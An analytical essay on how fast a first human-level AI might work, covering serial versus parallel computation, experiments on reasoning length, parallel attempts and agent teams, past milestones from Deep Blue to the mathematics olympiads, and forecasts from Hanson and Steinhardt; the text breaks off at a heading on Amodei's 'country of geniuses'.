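Computer scientists call a problem parallel if many processors can split the work and finish in few rounds, even when the problem is large. More precisely, the number of processors can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the number of rounds no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. For example, processors that add numbers in pairs need 20 rounds for a million numbers and 21 for two million.

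The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems hard to speed up by adding processors. Given a diagram of logic gates and a list of inputs, the task is to find the final output. Each gate's yes-or-no output depends on the results of earlier gates. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and extra processors have little to do because most gates' inputs have not been computed yet.

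Parallel processors can speed up some circuits. If the gates form a single row, each fed only by the one before, processors can work out separately what each stretch of the row would output for a yes and for a no, then combine the results in pairs. This fails when gates draw on many earlier results, because each stretch then has too many possible inputs to work through.

The circuit value problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Any problem in P can be efficiently converted into a circuit value problem, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give one for everything in P. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists.

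In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They argue that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and planning, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

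The better-supported examples come from physics. Colliding billiard balls can act as logic gates, so anyone who could quickly predict where any set of balls would end up could also quickly solve the circuit value problem. Some much simpler systems are just as hard to predict. In Rule 110, one such system, each cell in a row is either on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the row's state many steps later.

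The theory also explains why reasoning tokens help. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, however hard the problem. Each token the model writes lets it take more steps. Liu and colleagues prove that repeating passes doesn't give diffusion models more sequential steps in the same way. Their proof doesn't cover answers whose length grows with the problem, so a diffusion model that writes out a long argument may escape the limit.

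Copies can replace a long chain of steps by guessing, but only if there are a huge number of them. If each of 40 steps has two possible outcomes, the copies could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations at once and check which one is consistent. Each further step doubles the number of guesses, while a single copy working in order would need only one more step.

The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows without limit, so it doesn't show how much of a skilled person's work is sequential. Liu and colleagues accept that many practical cases may be easy to divide into parallel parts or have good approximate solutions. Their argument that mathematical questions are sequential is partly an analogy. The steps in a school mathematics problem depend on each other much as gates in a circuit do, but such a problem has only a few steps.

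They cite some direct evidence that depth can be worth more than width. In an experiment with a simulated humanoid robot, a network with eight narrow layers outperformed one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. But the depth of a small control network is only loosely comparable to the length of an argument.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Researchers can test the trade-off directly by giving a model a fixed number of tokens to use on either one long chain of reasoning or several short ones. Sharma and Chopra did this with five open models in *The Sequential Edge* (2025). In the parallel version, a model made three, six or nine independent attempts at each question and gave its most common answer. In the sequential version, it made the same number of attempts one after another, each building on those before. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens.

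The sequential version won 43 of the 45 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, which made six attempts at each problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. It solved 77% of the problems when the attempts ran in sequence and 30% when they ran in parallel. The average gap was about 18.5 percentage points on competition problems from two years, but only 4.5 points on graduate-level science questions.

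The limit of 4,096 tokens on each attempt probably exaggerates the gap, because a hard competition problem can easily take more reasoning than that. In the sequential version, the model can continue an unfinished attempt, but in the parallel version it has to start again, so extra attempts help little. When Qwen3-235B went from three parallel attempts to nine on the 2024 problems, its score fell from 43% to 40%.

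In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a problem in which short attempts fail for this reason. The model receives a list of connections in a network, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination can be reached from the starting point. The network is a kind of maze, with a short route, a long route and a dead end at each junction. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on different kinds of written reasoning, from the shortest route alone to a full search with wrong turns.

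The models trained on shortest routes couldn't tell which branch was right, and did about as well as someone choosing at random:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (3 × 4<sup>d−1</sup>)

Here d is the number of junctions. With five junctions, each attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of being right, so it would take about 1,770 attempts to have a 90% chance that at least one was right. With six junctions, it would take about 7,070. A model that had learned to search and turn back solved the mazes in a single long attempt.

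Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three ordinary reasoning models with about 32 billion weights each. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and voting helped only after that. Beyond that point, adding copies became a more efficient way to improve than lengthening the chains. The mazes are artificial, and the researchers expect the best mix of length and copies to vary by problem.

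Long routine tasks seem to behave similarly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B on tasks with many steps. Voting among several direct answers made the model slightly more reliable, but using the same number of tokens for reasoning helped much more.

The gap was smaller in a newer experiment with much longer chains. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 36 billion weights to write programs, check them and correct its mistakes. They tested it on 456 hard problems from programming competitions.

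| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several independent attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One attempt, repeatedly corrected | 160,000 | 49% |
| One attempt, corrected until gains stop | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 attempts, each repeatedly corrected | 7.6 million | 61% |

For the same number of tokens, correction beat independent attempts by four points. But the independent attempts can all run at once, so they finish sooner. The last row shows that copies still help after further correction stops helping. The 16 attempts averaged about 475,000 tokens each, so with enough hardware they would together take about as long as the single attempt in the row above. Running all 16 solved another 6% of the problems and used 15 times as many tokens.

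These comparisons understate how much of the work is parallel. In each round of correction, the model writes eight independent checks, which can also run in parallel. A single copy with 16 times the serial speed could still do everything the team did by making the 16 attempts in turn, and it would finish at about the same time.

### When parallel attempts do better

Other experiments favour parallel attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip their usual reasoning and write many direct solutions at once. The best of these, selected automatically, beat a single answer with full reasoning and took much less time. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) had two open models revise their answers up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts were much more likely to include a correct answer than repeated revision.

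Revising an answer differs from reasoning for longer about the problem. A model that revises without new information may repeat its mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues' model did better at revision partly because they had trained it to find errors and use what it found.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, inexpensive models. On 60 mathematics problems, letting a model choose among three of its attempts raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Having it criticise and revise one attempt raised accuracy by 0.8 points, though only two of the models could do this test.

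This comparison isn't fair per token, because the methods had the same maximum budget but spent different amounts. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the parallel method cost 17.6 cents a problem and revision cost 9.6 cents. But the comparison helps explain why the experiments disagree. Yang and colleagues allowed each attempt 131,072 tokens, 32 times Sharma and Chopra's limit. With that many tokens, a model can already reason at length, so further revision adds less. Extra length appears to help most when an attempt is too short to contain the necessary steps, and a separate attempt appears to help more once it is long enough.

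### Choosing the right answer

Many parallel attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a good one. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, giving 500 sets of three. At least one program was correct in 457 sets. Running the programs on the examples supplied with each problem picked out a correct one in 453 sets. When the models judged the programs themselves, they submitted a correct one in only 376 sets, mainly because they often failed to return a choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437.

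Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt each problem eight times. At least one attempt was correct for about 54% of problems, but when the model checked its own attempts, it selected a correct one for only 48%. Copies are therefore a better substitute for speed in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the results, than in work such as writing a strategy or judging evidence.

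Very hard problems need many attempts, even with perfect checking. A developer needs about ten copies if one attempt in ten succeeds, but about a million if one in a million does. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, each new one often takes exponentially more computation. It concludes that models will have to use more computation on individual answers.

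Agents face another difficulty because their actions have lasting effects. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database can't simply discard that attempt and use another copy's instead. Yang and colleagues therefore had agents compare several plans and carry out only one. This lowered the average success rate on office tasks by 4 to 5 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about the value of planning, however, because two of the models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice and never started the task.

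### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task and exchange results as they work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently before a final step combined their results, agents that received work from a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that had both a coordinator and direct discussion. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents more rounds of work to keep total computing budgets similar.

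| Task | Change in success rate with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, single agents succeeded 35% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63%. An analyst's question often has several parts, such as what a company has told regulators and what the press has reported. Different agents can research these parts at the same time. A single agent had to research them one at a time and ran out of rounds before it had searched widely enough.

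Planning in Minecraft gave the opposite result. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another the list of materials and a third the work. The first two did not need to be separate jobs, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds for stronger models, a human-level AI would gain little accuracy from a team on most tasks. A team might still finish sooner, because the study compared success for a given amount of computation, not the time taken. A developer in a hurry could also give each team member as much computation as the single agent had, which might remove much of the loss.

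The individual figures are uncertain. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so one task changes a success rate by five percentage points. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all their results. It explains 37% of the variation, although it identified the best kind of team for 87% of the combinations they had set aside for testing.

Later work supports the finding for tasks with linked steps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested single agents and teams on questions in which each fact leads to the next. With the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams. They explain this with the information-theory result that passing a message along can lose information about the original question but can't add any. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using everything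 in a long text, or when the team can spend more tokens.

Coordination also takes more effort as a team grows. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this for agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and higher in larger teams, so total token use grew faster than the team. This result doesn't measure speed or quality, and organising the agents better might move the best size well above eight.

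### How much progress do more researchers make?

Economists have a formula for the same problem in a whole field of research:

progress per year ∝ researchers<sup>λ</sup>

The economist Charles Jones included an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers in a 1995 model of economic growth, to allow for the possibility that researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but speeds it up by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

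Faster thinking doesn't cause this duplication. A team that thinks 100 times as fast does 100 years' thinking in a year, and each idea can build on earlier ones, so the team makes up to 100 times as much progress if nothing else holds it back. With λ at 0.5, 100 teams working at ordinary speed would make only ten times as much progress as one.

| λ | Progress by 100 ordinary teams | Ordinary teams needed to match one that is 100 times as fast |
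|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 4.6 million |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 720 |
| 0.9 | 63 times | 167 |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 |

Limited computing power for experiments would reduce the advantage of speed. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of AI research rises with labour to the power 0.55 when computing power stays the same. If that exponent reflects only the shortage of computing power, the fast team would make about 12.6 times as much progress as one ordinary team, and the 100 ordinary teams together would make about 3.5 times as much. The fast team's lead would shrink from tenfold to about 3.5-fold.

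The choice also depends on price. If Ultrafast makes GPT-6 Astra 14 times as fast, one fast copy costs as much per hour as 84 standard copies. For the same money, the standard copies would make more progress only if λ were above about 0.6.

Unfortunately, nobody knows λ well enough to make that choice with confidence. Estimates mostly come from comparing the number of researchers in a field, or the money spent on them, with a measure of progress such as crop yields or computing power. These records have trouble separating duplicated work from another reason why progress slows, which is that new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Economists usually represent this with a second exponent, β:

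growth rate of technology ∝ researchers<sup>λ</sup> ÷ (level of technology)<sup>β</sup>

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology improves by 2% a year, the growth rate stays steady only if λ × 4% equals β × 2%, so β must be twice λ. Steady growth reveals only this ratio, so a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1 fits the record as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. But having 100 times as many researchers would initially raise the pace tenfold with the first pair and a hundredfold with the second. Sudden changes in the number of researchers would help to separate the two exponents, but these are rare and often coincide with other changes, such as a war or a new technology. Forecasters therefore often choose λ by judgement.

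A good estimate for people might still be wrong for copies of an AI. A growing field may have to hire less able researchers, but every copy of a model is as able as the first. Copies can also share notes instantly and keep a complete record of failed ideas, which should reduce duplication. But because they have the same training, they are likely to think of the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so the thousandth copy may add less than the thousandth person. Research staffs have also grown by only a few per cent a year, while a developer could go from one copy to 100,000 in a day. An exponent estimated from gradual growth may not apply to such a jump.

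## Past systems that first matched people: fast or slow?

When machines first matched top people at a difficult task, they often worked at about the same speed, and sometimes far more slowly. Deep Blue played under the same time limits as the world chess champion in 1997. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on olympiad problems that students had to solve in hours. Cheaper or faster versions followed nine years later in chess, but within one or two years in the more recent cases.

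### Chess

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Hsu, who designed its chess chips, describes the machine in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or nearly 40 billion per move at the match's pace of about three minutes a move.

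An ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chips did for each position. A home computer of the time running 400 million instructions a second would have taken up to 20,000 times as long as Deep Blue to do the same search, or about 1,000 hours for each three-minute move.

Programs for home computers saved time by judging positions more crudely, and they played less well. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil puts them at 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings:

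expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>gap ÷ 400</sup>)

Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, so these programs could expect 9% to 15% of the points against him.

Chess computers did much better against grandmasters when both sides had to play quickly. According to Hsu, a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes per player. The first win at normal speed came 11 years later. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a home computer program in blitz and other shortened games, but beat the same program 1.5–0.5 at normal speed. Whether the computer was faster than a grandmaster therefore depended on how good the moves had to be.

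Deep Blue needed more than extra speed to beat Kasparov. In their first match, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but then Kasparov worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. IBM said the 1997 version was twice as fast, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Hsu's team could have made it another two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they used the time to improve its chess knowledge.

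Smaller machines took several years to catch up. Slides from the Hot Chips conference suggest that a system with one of the 480 chips already played at the level of a strong grandmaster. Hsu thought in 1999 that a faster chip might let a desktop or laptop computer beat the world champion. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz, running on a PC with ordinary processors, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

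### Go

The change was quicker in Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Each side had two hours per game and then about a minute for each further move. AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's AI chips. Fourteen months later, a stronger version running on four chips beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

Later in 2017, DeepMind tested the neural network of AlphaGo Zero, a newer version of AlphaGo, without look-ahead search. The network chose each move in a single forward pass, yet played almost as well as the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using 176 GPUs. In two years, the computation needed for a professional-quality move had fallen from a long search on many machines to one pass through a network.

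### Mathematics olympiads

In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students compete in two 4.5-hour sessions of three problems each, an average of 90 minutes per problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two systems had together solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal.

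AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, about 1/280 of the average time students were allowed per problem. AlphaProof solved three others, the slowest of which took three days, or 48 times that average. These figures exclude the time people first spent translating the problems into a formal language. The comparison is also unfair to AlphaProof, because one of its problems was solved by only five of the 609 contestants, and many of the other contestants might have failed even with three days.

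AlphaProof was slow partly because it kept training during the contest. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* explains that, for each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and learned from trying to prove them. This training can take several days, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Writing out a proof faster would have saved little of that time.

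A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google model had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. The model read the problems in ordinary language and explored several solutions at once. An OpenAI model got the same score under the students' rules and without tools, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

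Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes OpenAI's gold-medal result to raising the model's thinking time from seconds to hours. Earlier models had answered much faster than students, but not well enough to win gold.

The 2025 models worked within a limit of 4.5 hours per session, but they may have finished much sooner. The problems were also unusually easy to finish in that time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates five of the six as easy to medium, and the sixth, which neither company's model solved, as one of the hardest since 2000.

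In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, achieved perfect scores of 42 at the maths Olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 students. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote used the lightest model in its family. According to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026), the companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit answers within a set period. The systems' time was therefore limited, but the deadline alone doesn't show how fast they worked.

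The price had fallen sharply by then. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave the 2026 problems to several models and had graders score the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than a gold medal required, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or $17. This is one vendor's test, but even $17 is little for a medal-winning performance two years after AlphaProof's three-day proofs.

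### Programming contests and visual puzzles

At the finals of the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 in that time, and the best student team solved 11. Google's system solved ten, including eight in the first 45 minutes. The machines were therefore at least as fast as the best students overall, and Google's was probably much faster on the easier problems. Neither company published how much hardware it used, so the cost of running the systems that fast is unknown.

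OpenAI's o3 was expensive when it first did well on ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. People can usually do this within minutes, and the test's organisers had paid them about $5 per puzzle. In December 2024, o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, taking 1.3 minutes per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5% and took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, which the organisers later estimated had cost $4,500 per puzzle.

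The longer run used 172 times as much computation but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because the extra money mostly paid for more attempts, many of them run in parallel, rather than faster ones. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle. By September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, listed the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5%.

### Research proofs in 2026

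AI has since solved problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdos* dates several of these results. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August, with solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Willison, 2026).

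Running times are harder to find than proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. OpenAI did disclose the cost of its ten solutions, which Willison reports was less than $2,000 each at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices.

That price gives a rough limit on the time. At $30 per million output tokens, $2,000 buys at most 67 million tokens. A single copy writing 54 tokens a second would take about two weeks to write them. A hundred copies could do it in under three and a half hours if the work divided perfectly. The actual times could be anywhere in that range, or below it if the model used fewer tokens.

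Comparing two weeks with a decade doesn't show that the model was faster than mathematicians, because they don't spend ten years working continuously on every open problem. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent on these ten, and the hours they would have needed are unknown because they hadn't solved them.

One earlier problem, open for 42 years, is better documented. According to TokenFeed's *Math is the road to AGI*, the mathematician Ernest Ryu spent 40 hours on it alone without success, then solved it in three evenings with ChatGPT. The evenings came to about 12 hours, so Ryu worked at least 3.3 times as fast with the model as without it. But he guided the model and checked its work, and may have learned something useful in the first 40 hours.

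### Is AI always faster once it works?

One commenter on Erdil's post claimed that AI has been much faster than people at every task it has been able to do, giving arithmetic, text and pictures as examples. If this is a general rule, the first human-level AI should also be much faster than people.

Erdil replied that the claim is close to a tautology, because people say that AI can do a task only when it can beat top players or experts in a reasonable time. The list therefore includes only fast successes. For example, nobody announced that computers had mastered Go when programs were at the level of good amateurs, although with vastly more time those programs could have played better than any professional.

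Another commenter defended a weaker rule, that if a system learns from data and reaches human level at a task, it can be run significantly faster than a person. The rule doesn't cover Deep Blue, whose strength came largely from searching through moves with rules people had written. The commenter also denied that 1990s chess programs were simply slow grandmasters. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people studied the most promising lines in depth and so gained more from the extra time than programs did. Home computers also had so little memory that they might not have been able to use a very long search.

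Figures in Hsu's article help explain the difference. Looking four half-moves further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand, or by about 5.6 for each half-move. A computer with 20,000 times as long to think could therefore look only about six half-moves further ahead. A person with more time can follow only the lines they choose.

But this objection is about a different question. As a third commenter pointed out, Erdil's comparison gives the machine extra time and the person only the usual amount. A person who thought ten times as slowly as everyone else would also lose every game played at equal time, but would be a slow player rather than a bad one. The objection does show that extra time can't always make up for a lack of skill. A program with a poor method may need so much time that calling it "slow but human-level" is meaningless.

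The milestone cases allow a rough test of both positions.

| Case | Time for people | Time for the machine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | about 3 minutes a move | the same | A PC beat the champion in 2006 |
| Go, 2016 | 2 hours a game, then about a minute a move | the same | A stronger version used a twelfth as many chips in 2017 |
| IMO geometry problem, 2024 | 90 minutes on average | 19 seconds | – |
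| Slowest IMO problem solved, 2024 | 90 minutes on average | 3 days | A new system met the contest limit in 2025 |
| IMO, 2025 | 4.5 hours a session | at most the same | A small model reached gold level for 12 cents in 2026 |
| ICPC, 2025 | 5 hours | at most the same | – |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3's best score, 2024 | a few minutes a puzzle | 13.8 minutes a puzzle | A better score cost nearly 400 times less in 2025 |

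AlphaProof contradicts the claim that AI is always far faster once it works. It also counts against the weaker rule, because it learned from data and was slow on its hardest problems. The rule holds only if it allows for later versions, and then it must set a deadline for them, because almost any machine will eventually become fast given unlimited time for improvement.

Erdil's reply fits the cases better, but not perfectly. Google DeepMind announced that its system had reached a silver-medal standard even though some of its solutions had taken far longer than the rules allow. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser 2024), an online discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked within minutes whether three days on one problem could count as a silver medal, and added that the students would also have solved more problems with that much time. So people don't wait for a system to reach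 a reasonable speed before announcing a success, but they may withhold full credit until it does.

Erdil also offered a version of the claim that isn't a tautology, which is that the computing power a machine needs to compete with top people falls steeply, so machines go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. The Go, olympiad and ARC-AGI cases support this, though for some of them only the cost is known, not the time. Chess supports it less well, since it took nine years for play at the world champion's level to become possible on an ordinary PC. Erdil doesn't attribute the quick change to serial speed, and in these cases most of the gains came from better methods, cheaper hardware and more copies.

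The type of task also seems to matter. Machines were fast from the start at arithmetic and at writing text, where they produce a result in a short, fixed series of steps. They were slower on tasks that required a long search or many attempts, such as chess, AlphaProof's hardest problems and o3's puzzles. Developers could get better results on these tasks by using more time or computing power, so they had good reason to use as much as they could. A human-level AI would do both kinds of work, so it could be very fast at most of a job and slow at the few parts that earlier models couldn't do.

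### Would its speed start high?

Human-level AI can't be the first AI to write faster than people, because language models did so years earlier. In 2022, PaLM wrote about nine times as fast as people talk, but it was far from matching experts.

The amount of expert-quality work one worker finishes in a day could jump. Suppose a job has ten parts that must be done in order, and an expert needs an hour for each. An AI can do nine of them in five minutes each, but an expert has to do the tenth. Working on one job at a time, the AI and the expert finish each job in an hour and 45 minutes, compared with ten hours for the expert alone.

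| Who does the job | Time per job | Hours worked a day | Jobs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 10 hours | 8 | 0.8 |
| AI for nine parts, expert for one | 1 hour 45 minutes | 8 | 4.6 |
| AI alone, last part takes 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 24 | 28.8 |
| AI alone, last part takes 2 days | 48 hours 45 minutes | 24 | 0.5 |

If the next model can do the last part of the job in five minutes, output immediately rises more than sixfold, even though the AI writes no faster than before. Working around the clock triples output, and the rest of the gain comes from no longer waiting an hour for the expert. If the model needs two days for the last part, as AlphaProof might have, it finishes fewer jobs than an expert working alone.

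In that case, the company would keep using the expert until the AI could do the last part in less than four and a half hours, because replacing the expert sooner wouldn't increase output. If the AI's time for that part fell gradually from two days, output would start to rise at that point without a jump, and then climb steeply. Output would jump only if the AI were fast at the hardest part as soon as it could do it at all. This can happen on a narrow task, as it did with AlphaGeometry 2, which took 19 seconds, but it may not, since AlphaProof took three days.

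AI Impacts also argues that the world's total intelligence need not leap suddenly when a developer can quickly run many copies of an advanced system. New software usually replaces software that was only slightly worse and that also ran on many machines. This argument is good if the earlier models could do nearly the whole job, but weaker if an expert still had to do one part of every job, because the supply of experts then limited the total work done, however many copies there were.

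Computer chess offers some evidence against a jump at human level. AI Impacts identifies one jump in the ratings of chess programs, worth a little over five years of earlier progress, but it came in 2007, ten years after Deep Blue's victory and a year after Deep Fritz's. These ratings measure playing strength rather than speed, but a stronger program can usually reach the old standard in less time. AI Impacts says it would take "starting high" more seriously if history showed that valuable technologies tended to begin this way.

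### A small, hand-picked sample

These cases are few, and they are famous because the machines succeeded. The researcher Noam Brown, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. It hadn't spent much on each one, so some of them might have been solved with a longer run. If so, the published solutions are the ones that came quickly, and typical problems of the same importance would take longer.

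Contests bias the comparison in a different way. The rules set the time limit, while companies choose when to enter and how much hardware to bring. A company will enter as soon as its system can win within the limit, so the first victory will tend to come when machine and human times are about equal. Someone who looked only at such victories could wrongly conclude that machines reach human speed and human skill at the same time.

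Games and contest problems also have clear rules and checkable answers. Much skilled work has neither. In the studies of office tasks, agents finished sooner but often did worse work. None of the milestone systems had to learn a new job over several months, as a human-level AI might have to.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdos avoids some of the selection by fixing a list of 68 open problems in advance, giving each model a default budget of $300 per problem and reporting every result. But the budget limits cost but not time, and $300 can go toward one long attempt or many short ones. A similar test of speed would need to record how long each attempt took, including the failures, and how long experts spent on the same problems.

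## Forecasts that put a number on the speed

Published forecasts put the speed of advanced AI at 5 to 1,000 times that of a person, often with hundreds of thousands or millions of copies running at once. These numbers are hard to compare because forecasters use different human baselines, and some time whole tasks while others count words. Some forecasts also define the AI they predict as fast, so they are not evidence about whether the first human-level AI would be.

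### Emulated brains

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by "ems", which are scanned human brains emulated on computers. Hanson, an economist, expects ems within about a century, before other kinds of AI reach human level. An em's speed is simple to define because all parts of its mind speed up together.

Hanson argues that the hardware cost of running an em (an emulated human brain) is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. The brain divides its work among billions of slow cells, so faster circuits could do the same work in less time without a redesign. Hanson derives the limit in the chapter *Scales*. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If emulating one firing takes 10,000 switches in a row, an em could run about a million times as fast as a person.

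That calculation treats the switching time of a single fast circuit as a computer's clock tick. An overclocked chip in liquid nitrogen reached 8.79 gigahertz. At that rate, 10,000 ticks take 1.14 microseconds, and the speed multiple falls to about 17,600. Hanson acknowledges that energy and cooling could lower the limit.

Most ems would run far below it, within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Two of Hanson's observations help explain this figure. First, the em economy might double every few weeks, so slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. At 1,000 times human speed, a month feels like 83 years, long enough for a whole career. Second, faster ems would have trouble talking across a city. A signal takes at least a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running at 1,000 times human speed.

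Ems could also run very slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* puts Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems at one ten-billionth of human speed. Slowing down further would save little because of the cost of memory.

According to Hanson's chapter *Variations*, the first ems run at about human speed, but most move to much higher speeds early in the era.

### Language models in 2030

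*What will GPT-2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) forecasts that the leading language model of 2030 will process words five times as fast as a person thinks, with a central range of 0.5 to 20 times. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. This is the rate of condensed inner speech, before people expand it into full sentences, and it is close to estimates for reading and listening.

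In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human baseline, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641. Steinhardt expected larger models to slow generation down and better hardware and software to speed it up, and was very unsure which effect would be larger. He set his median at five times human speed because he judged that further speed would bring diminishing practical benefits.

The number of copies depends on the computing power used in training, which the developer can later use to run the model. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as 900 billion forward passes, enough for about 3,400 years of human thought. Steinhardt expected training computation to be enough for 1.8 million years of thought by 2030, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The 1.8 million years are of thinking without breaks, equal to about 7.6 million years of 40-hour weeks. If training lasted 1.2 years,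 the same hardware could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Steinhardt adds that the model could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, because each copy runs at five times human speed. This confuses speed with throughput. Hardware that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed can run only 300,000 at five times that speed, so the work takes 1.2 years either way. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as much hardware.

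Steinhardt also thought a developer could reach 125 times human speed by giving up four fifths of the throughput. The same hardware would then run 2,400 copies, if communication between the chips didn't slow them down.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

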